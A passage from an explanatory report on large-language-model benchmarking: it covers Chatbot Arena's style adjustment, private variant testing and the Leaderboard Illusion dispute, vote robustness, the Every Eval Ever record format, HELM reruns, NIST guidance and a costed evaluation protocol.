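| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

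Four of these models were tied for 6th before the adjustment and ranged from 4th to 18th after it. On a separate list for hard prompts, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th and GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th. LMSYS also wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank didn't change and it moved up only one place on hard prompts.

The adjusted ranking can take away credit that a model deserves. LMSYS pointed out that a reply may be longer because it explains its reasoning, which also makes it better. Only an experiment that varied length and formatting at random could separate the effect of style from that of quality, and LMSYS hoped to run one. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the adjusted ranking has been the default view since May 2025. Arena launched a leaderboard for models with web search that August and soon switched it to unadjusted ratings, because style affected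 those votes differently.

### Private testing before Llama 4

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels, and users enjoy trying them. In April 2025, Singh and colleagues published a critique of how this worked in practice. Several of them worked at Cohere, whose models Arena ranks, and they started the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in few battles. They combined records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers. To find unreleased models, they also collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025.

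*The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private models from Meta in those battles, all in the month before Meta released Llama 4, and ten from Google. It found none from academic labs. Developers saw the results privately and could withdraw any model they didn't want to release. The paper's later conference version says that the provider with 27 variants then made one public, which ranked second on the leaderboard.

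Choosing the best of many entries inflates a rating even if all the entries are equally good. Each measured rating is the true rating plus a random error. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest of $n$ measured ratings is expected to be

$$R+c_n\sigma$$

where $c_n$ is about 0.56 for two entries, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. With 1,000 votes for each entry, $\sigma$ is 11 points, so the best of 27 would appear about 22 points better than it is. New votes dilute this luck. If the winner collects another 3,000 votes after its release and the old votes still count, the expected excess falls to 5.5 points. If Arena discarded the old votes, it would fall to zero.

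If the variants differ in quality, selecting among them also yields a better model. That part of the gain is real, provided that model is the one released to the public.

Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect. Their paper gives the result as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Under the formula above, these results would require standard deviations of 65 and 27 points, respectively. Both are much larger than the voting error for 1,000 votes, so the simulated variants must also have differed in quality, or had far fewer votes.

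In March 2025, they then tried it on Arena itself by submitting two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling Arena that the copies were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The 95% intervals were about ±21 points. Two identical entries with that much error would differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. Still, it shows that a developer who submits two copies and keeps the better score can gain several places by luck.

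Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so there was probably some real difference between the versions. Cohere had considered both good enough to release, and the Arena votes gave it a reason to choose one over the other.

### Unequal exposure

Singh and colleagues also found that some models appeared in far more battles than others. On their busiest days, individual models from OpenAI and Google took part in up to 34% of all battles, while the peak for Reka, a small developer, was 3.3%. These peaks exaggerate the usual difference. Over the whole period, OpenAI's models received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined.

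More battles make a model's rating more precise but don't in themselves raise it, because the calculation accounts for how often each model played. They also give the developer more examples of what users ask. A developer that serves its own model sees every prompt sent to it. If another company hosts the model, the developer may have to rely on public data or ask Arena for a sample of up to 20%. This favours proprietary models over many open-weight ones.

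To find out whether the data would help, the team fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on mixtures with different amounts of it. They compared its replies with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, using GPT-4o as the judge. The model won 23.5% of the comparisons with no Arena data in the mixture and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of it. Its MMLU score fell from 66.5% to 65.9%, so training on Arena data made the judge prefer its replies more often but did not improve its score on academic questions.

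Arena had also almost entirely stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, although its official list of retired models contained only 47. It had dropped about 88% of open-weight models, 89% of fully open-source ones and 80% of proprietary ones. The lack of notice seems more serious than the difference between these rates.

### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* fairly objects that the 100-point gain came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread. It estimates that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. The estimate is plausible, since the formula above gives about 14 points for the same case, but it covers only the gain from luck. Developers also learn which variant voters prefer. LMArena considers this a benefit because a good benchmark should help people find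 the best model, but the fine-tuning experiment suggests that a model can become more popular with voters without becoming better.

Arena replied that the confidence intervals for the two identical copies overlapped. They did, and there was no sign that the measurement had gone wrong. But a developer could still keep whichever score happened to be higher, which was the complaint.

Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere that year, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It added that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. Yet in the same reply it promised to state explicitly in a future version of the policy that all developers may test several variants. Smaller developers could easily have missed a rule that Arena hadn't yet made explicit,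 and Cohere says it learned of the practice only by asking.

The dispute over how much data open models received comes mostly from counting different sets of models as open. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% and gave its own of 40.9%. The paper's 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

As Arena pointed out, the fine-tuning experiment was scored on ArenaHard, which uses a fixed set of prompts and a model as the judge, so the 112% improvement doesn't translate into rating points. But ArenaHard ranks models in much the same order as Arena's voters do, so the experiment is still reasonable evidence that the data help. Arena also confirmed that it showed the best models more often, to make the site more enjoyable to use.

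In its first response, Arena said it published scores only for models that developers went on to release. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, called this disappointing, because a developer could still test dozens of models and release only the winner. He wanted a footnote for each top model giving the number of variants its developer had tried. The critics made a good case that testing and exposure were unequal, but they didn't establish how many points any company had gained. Arena showed that luck alone was unlikely to add 100 points, but it still let developers test many variants and release only the best.

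### The Llama 4 model that the public didn't get

A few weeks before the critique appeared, Meta released Llama 4 with a high Arena ranking for its Maverick model. Meta had customised the ranked version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", to appeal to human voters, and it differed from the version people could download.

In a statement that Willison (2025) recorded on 8 April, Arena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that Meta's interpretation of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles so that people could see what voters had preferred, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, and promised to change its rules.

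Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the current rules. A developer that wants a rating published before a model's full release must confirm in writing that the public will get an identical model within two weeks. If the released version differs, Arena removes the model until it has tested the public one. Developers must also keep a ranked model available for at least 30 days.

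These rules still allow entries that include more than the model itself. Arena accepts models available only through a public service such as ChatGPT, which may add its own instructions. An April 2026 version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also let the developer choose a system prompt, but the current version no longer mentions this.

### How few votes can change first place

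Huang and colleagues found that removing two votes from Arena's published data, 0.003% of the total, was enough to change the top model. Testing every combination of votes would have taken far too long, so they estimated how strongly each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings exactly. Because of that recalculation, every change they report is real, though the method could miss some fragile rankings.

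The result is less serious than it sounds. If one model had won 501 of 1,000 battles against another, removing three of those wins would reverse their order. Such a small lead is not good evidence that one model is better, and a rank spread would normally show the two as tied. The finding is a problem mainly for people who treat first place as meaningful in itself. Rankings from MT-bench, which used carefully written prompts and expert judges, were noticeably more robust. Replacing human voters with model judges made no consistent difference to robustness.

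Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaderboard Hacking* that vote-based rankings in general are also open to deliberate manipulation, and proposed defences. Arena has filtered out users with statistically abnormal voting patterns since September 2025. It also discards votes on prompts that try to reveal a model's identity. Its limit on how often a very common prompt can count removes about 10% of all votes.

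### Arena in 2026

In June 2026, Arena's chief executive reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors (Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*). With so many votes, random error hardly matters for well-established models, but Arena's visitors and their prompts may not represent other people's needs well.

Arena has adopted some of its critics' recommendations. It now keeps a public list of retired models, and since July 2025 it has given less weight to battles between models that appear often. Arena says this weighting keeps the ratings unbiased however it chooses the pairs, though reweighting can't show how a retired model would handle newer prompts. Since September 2025, it has also marked the ratings of anonymously tested models as preliminary until they receive enough new votes after release.

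Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every private result and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once, suggesting three. Arena has done neither, so developers can still test several variants, see the ratings privately and withdraw any variants they don't want. The number they can test is limited only by what Arena's system can handle. At least one model in every battle must be public, and at least 20% of battles must involve only public models.

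Arena also sells its services to companies that it ranks. In September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, which gives model developers and other businesses detailed analyses based on its users' feedback. By June 2026, the company's annualised revenue had passed $100 million. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, notes that this revenue depends on customers' usage and is not recurring. In October, investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

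Arena has a considerable conflict of interest, because the companies with the most to gain from a high rank are also natural customers for the analyses it sells. Nobody appears to have shown that paying customers get better ratings, but a developer could use the analyses to learn what Arena's voters like and train its next model accordingly, without anyone altering the ratings. Arena publishes its rating code and some of its data, so outsiders can check the calculation, but they can't reproduce the full leaderboard without the votes it keeps private.

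## What must be recorded for scores to be compared

Outsiders can't find even the basic settings for most published benchmark scores. In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered published results from leaderboards, harness logs and other sources and checked what information came with each score. By June 2026 they had 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

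### An audit of 100,000 results

| What the audit counted | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of model, benchmark and metric that lacked at least one basic setting | 96.5% | 50,461 |
| Pairs of model and benchmark that only one party had reported | 98.2% | 49,865 |
| Groups with scores from several organisations that differed by more than the audit's threshold | 51.9% | 181 |

For an ordinary test, the basic settings are the temperature and the limit on reply length. A record passes if it gives both, even if it omits the prompt, the reasoning effort and the host. Records for agent benchmarks must also include a plan and limits for the run, and all of them lacked these. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider reported a score for the same model and benchmark. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them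 on average.

A setting that is missing from the collection may still be public, for example on an evaluator's methodology page that the conversion software doesn't read. The same problem affects the audit's finding that the median benchmark has only 3 of the 28 recommended documentation fields (10.7%). Most of the 28 fields come from "cards", which software writes from a benchmark's paper and web pages, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, those with a card scored 93% for documentation and the rest scored 11%. The low median therefore mostly shows that many benchmarks don't have a card yet.

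The audit flags a group of scores if the highest and lowest differ by more than 5% of the metric's range:

$$\frac{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}{m_{\max}-m_{\min}}>0.05$$

For accuracy, the audit flags gaps of more than five points, whatever the size of the test. On a 30-question competition, two questions are worth 6.7 points, so two runs of the same system could differ by more than the threshold by chance. On MMLU, the threshold is too loose. The audit would have flagged none of the 13 gaps between developers' scores and HELM's reruns in the earlier table, even though Claude 2.1 fell from 6th place to 11th.

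The 51.9% comes from a small and unusual sample. About 900 model-benchmark pairs had more than one reporter, and the audit found diverging scores in 7.2% of them. On MMLU-Pro, 166 models had scores from at least two organisations, and the audit flagged only six entries. The software probably couldn't compare the scores for many of the other pairs. For example, HELM calls its MMLU-Pro metric "COT correct", so the software keeps it separate from other organisations' "accuracy".

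Errors in matching names could raise or lower the figure, because treating two benchmarks as one creates false disagreements and splitting one benchmark into two hides real ones. Reuel and colleagues checked 200 model names and 200 benchmark names by hand and found that the software had identified 98.3% of the models correctly but only 77.4% of the benchmarks.

Some disagreements between scores are too large to be chance. For GPT-5 on MATH-500, LLM Stats, a site that collects scores, lists 84.7% and Artificial Analysis lists 98.9%, a difference of 71 questions out of 500. Reuel and colleagues think different setups are the likely cause. The records are too incomplete to confirm this, since 202 of GPT-5's 213 results lack at least one basic setting. "Llama 3.2" has MMLU-Pro scores of 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact, but that name covers models from 1 to 90 billion parameters,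 so the two organisations may not have tested the same one.

### One record, field by field

The audit used results from Every Eval Ever, a public database and record format that Batzner and colleagues developed with feedback from about 150 researchers. Each record describes one evaluation run of one model.

| Field | Contents | Required |
|---|---|---|
| `schema_version` | Version of the record format | Yes |
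| `evaluation_id` | Identifier for the run | Yes |
| `evaluation_timestamp` | When the evaluator ran the test | No |
| `retrieved_timestamp` | When someone created the record | Yes |
| `source_metadata` | Who produced the result, their relationship to the developer, and whether it comes from a run or a publication | Yes |
| `eval_library` | The harness and its version | Yes |
| `model_info` | The model and its developer, with the API provider or inference engine if known | Yes |
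| `evaluation_results` | One entry for each score | Yes |
| `detailed_evaluation_results` | Link to a file with the result for each question | No |

Each entry in `evaluation_results` must name the test, identify the dataset, define the metric and give the score. The metric's definition includes whether a higher number is better, which isn't obvious for a metric like toxicity. An entry can also have its own identifier and date, and a `generation_config` field for the temperature, length limit and other settings.

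The settings are optional because the designers wanted to accept existing results, most of which would fail a stricter rule. A valid record can therefore be of little use for comparison. Across the database's 31 source formats, an average of 23% of records include the temperature. The API provider is unknown for more than 98% of runs.

The optional file of individual questions has a row for each one.

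| Fields | Contents |
|---|---|
| `schema_version` | Version of the format for individual questions |
| `evaluation_id`, `evaluation_result_id`, `model_id`, `evaluation_name` | Links to the run, the score, the model and the test |
| `sample_id`, `sample_hash` | The question's number, and a fingerprint calculated from its text and reference answer |
| `interaction_type` | Single reply, conversation or agent run |
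| `input` | The prompt, reference answer and any options |
| `output` or `messages` | The reply, or the whole conversation with any tool calls |
| `answer_attribution` | The extracted answer, where it was in the reply, and the extraction method |
| `evaluation` | The score for this question |
| `token_usage`, `performance` | Tokens and time used |
| `error` | Refusals, timeouts and API failures |
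| `metadata` | Other details, such as subject or difficulty |

In one record from April 2026, the company Writer reports that Kimi K2 Thinking scored 0.8434 on GPQA-Diamond, with 167 of the 198 questions correct. The record identifies the harness as version 0.3.0 of Writer's own software and specifies which copy of the dataset Writer used. Only the second file shows which 31 questions the model got wrong.

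### HELM's results against a local rerun

Batzner and colleagues tested the format by rerunning three older open-weight models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on 14 HELM benchmarks. They converted HELM's official results and their own to the same format and compared the scores question by question. They matched questions by fingerprint, which required the text to be the same in both sets of results.

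On Entity-Matching, which asks whether two shop listings describe the same product, none of the two sides' questions matched. Both sides had used the same HELM recipe and had 1,000 questions, numbered identically. HELM draws the questions from a table using a fixed random seed, but a newer version of the data-processing software put the rows in a different order, so the same seed drew different questions. Comparing by question number would have produced an agreement figure for answers to unrelated questions.

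The empty Pythia replies mentioned earlier had a different cause. HELM had set the host to stop at the first line break, and each reply began with one. HELM cut off everything from that point and scored the empty reply zero. The local run generated text with different software, and its replies weren't empty.

On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores agreed for all three models. This test uses a temperature of 1, so some disagreement is normal. If a model has a probability $p$ of getting a question right, two independent runs agree on it with probability

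$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

which is 82% when $p$ is 0.9 and 50% when it is 0.5. The files also show that HELM had kept only one reply per question, although its settings asked for five. Its score for success in any of five attempts was therefore the same as its score for one attempt.

### What a record can repair

With the original replies, an evaluator can extract the answers again, calculate the standard error of a difference, or leave out questions with a wrong answer key. Results for each question can also help when models have answered different parts of a test. Batzner and colleagues fitted a model from educational testing to three datasets, including results from 69 models on GPQA-Diamond. It gives each model $j$ an ability $\theta_j$ and each question $i$ a difficulty $b_i$. The chance of a correct answer is

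$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-b_i)}}$$

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance for one of difficulty 2. Evaluators could use such estimates to adjust for a few missing questions, but they can't use them to correct for a prompt or an effort setting that affected only one model.

LLaMA-65B's two MMLU scores, 63.7% and 48.8%, could both be valid records in the database. A reader could tell from the harness field that the scores shouldn't be compared, but couldn't use it to convert one into the other. To compare the 48.8% with another model's score from the original MMLU code, someone would have to rerun one of the models, if it is still available.

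Missing details can also leave the cause of a difference unknown. Batzner and colleagues had to look beyond the converted records, in HELM's source code and older logs, to find out which host had probably served Pythia. They couldn't explain some smaller differences.

### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary guidance on benchmark testing (AI 800-2). According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency published the initial draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The draft covers choosing benchmarks to suit an objective, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a separate draft in November on measuring how much AI helps people do things.

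In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice* (2026), which builds on the January draft. This is the new name of the network of government institutes whose joint tests came up earlier. The guidance recommends always scoring replies with the same criteria and graders. Fixed prompts and settings suit a test of whether a prompt works better for one model than another. To find out what a model is capable of, however, the evaluator may have to adapt the prompt, and should then record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The guidance also says evaluators should check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample.

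*Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, summarises what the network wants evaluators to record: the model, settings, prompts and scoring methods. HELM records most of this. Its files for a run contain the settings, every prompt and reply, the time of each request and the score for each question, though the Pythia case shows that the host can be hard to identify. Epoch AI also publishes its prompts, replies and scores, but only for its own runs.

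Artificial Analysis explains its procedures in more detail than most, including its weights, repeats and rules for failed requests. But the Artificial Analysis data feed that Every Eval Ever reads contains scores, prices and speeds, so someone who has only that feed can't check whether a particular reply was marked correctly.

In a separate report, AI 800-3, NIST applied statistical models to the results of 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond and two other benchmarks. In many cases, the statistical models measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods. They also estimated each question's difficulty, which evaluators can't do from total scores.

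### A protocol for twenty systems

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare ten open-weight and ten proprietary systems on 1,000 difficult questions with short answers that a program can check. The questions come from at least 100 sources, because Qiu found that variants of the same few problems add little information.

The evaluator first writes down the claim to be tested, which might be that system A answers more of these questions correctly than system B when both are used through their public APIs in January 2027, with high reasoning effort and no tools. This claim compares systems rather than models alone. By the earlier estimate, naming A and B in advance lowers the lead needed on 1,000 questions from 4.6 points to 2.5.

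The evaluator then chooses a dated snapshot of each proprietary model where one exists, and records the exact version of each open-weight model. The evaluator runs all the tests within two weeks and alternates requests among the twenty systems, so that a temporary fault like Anthropic's in 2025 would affect only part of a system's run and show up as a change over time.

Each open-weight model runs at one named host, because scores for the same model vary between hosts. Before the main test, the evaluator runs every system on GPQA-Diamond and compares its score with a trusted score from the same settings. If chance variation in a score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1. A gap of more than about four points, or about two standard deviations, therefore needs an explanation. This check would catch an ignored effort setting,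 but probably not a host that occasionally substitutes another model.

The next step is a pilot of 50 questions per system, in which a person reads all 1,000 replies and compares them with the extracted answers. At a minute each, this takes about 17 hours. The pilot has to include every system because extraction rules that work for one can fail for another. Even if the program extracts the right answer from all 50 of a system's replies, its true error rate for that system could be nearly 6%. After the main run, the evaluator should therefore also read the replies that the program couldn't parse and a sample of the ones it could.

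In the main run, every system answers each question four times, twice with one prompt template and once with each of two others. Repeating a template shows how much the answers change by chance. If answers differ more between templates than between the two uses of the same template, the wording probably matters. The final score gives each template equal weight. All answers are written replies because likelihood scoring isn't possible for many proprietary models.

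The main run uses each system's highest standard effort setting, with a length limit that almost no pilot reply reaches. Because "high" means different things at different companies, the evaluator also runs each system once at its lowest setting to show how much of its score depends on effort. The evaluator publishes the token counts and cost of both runs.

The evaluator labels each reply as correct, wrong, unreadable, declined by the model, blocked by a filter, cut off, or a failed request. The evaluator retries failed requests and turns off automatic fallback to another model. The published table gives one score that counts all remaining failures as wrong and another that leaves them out, because the choice can matter as much as it did for Fable 5.

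At the end, every system answers 100 of the questions again, to check for changes during the two weeks.

| Step | Calls per system | Total calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond check | 198 | 3,960 |
| Pilot | 50 | 1,000 |
| Main run, four answers per question | 4,000 | 80,000 |
| Run at the lowest effort | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Final check | 100 | 2,000 |
| **Total** | **5,348** | **106,960** |

The cost depends mainly on how much the models write. Suppose replies average 10,000 tokens at high effort and 2,000 at low effort, and a million output tokens costs $20 for the proprietary models and $2 for the open-weight ones. The output would then cost about $10,000, nearly all of it for the proprietary half. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating all roughly 230,000 evaluations in their database would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, but they assume only 20 output tokens per question.

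Four answers per question also make the ranking more precise. Suppose two equal systems disagree on 16% of questions when each answers once, and half of the variance in the difference between their scores comes from randomness in the replies. Using four answers instead of one then reduces the lead needed to separate any pair from 4.6 points to about 3.7. If the twenty scores are spread evenly over 24 points, a 3.7-point lead spans about three places, so the evaluator should publish tiers or rank intervals instead of positions from 1 to 20.

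Publishing every prompt and reply lets others check the work but may also put the questions into future models' training data. One compromise is to release the transcripts for some questions and only the fingerprints and verdicts for the rest. Another evaluator with the same private questions could then confirm that the questions match without anyone publishing their text.

### When money is short

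The evaluator can drop the lowest-effort run first, since the main claim doesn't depend on it, and then the repeated answers. They can still vary the prompt by randomly assigning one of the three templates to each question and using the same assignment for every system.

If the main run is limited to 20,000 calls, asking 1,000 questions once each is much better than asking 250 questions four times each. Under the same assumptions as before, telling any two models apart would take a lead of 4.6 points with the first design and 7.3 points with the second.

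The pilot should stay because it needs only 1,000 calls and can reveal errors larger than the gaps between models. The GPQA-Diamond check should stay at least for the ten open-weight models, which run on outside hosts. With these two steps and one answer per question, the comparison takes about 23,000 calls and costs roughly $2,350. Recording versions, dates, settings and failures adds almost nothing to these totals.

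If even this is too expensive, the evaluator should test fewer systems. Testing ten systems on all 1,000 questions would cost about half as much, if half the systems are still proprietary. That would leave only 45 pairs to compare, so the lead needed to tell any two systems apart would fall to 4.1 points. Keeping all twenty systems and halving the questions would save nearly as much, but the required lead would rise to 6.5 points.
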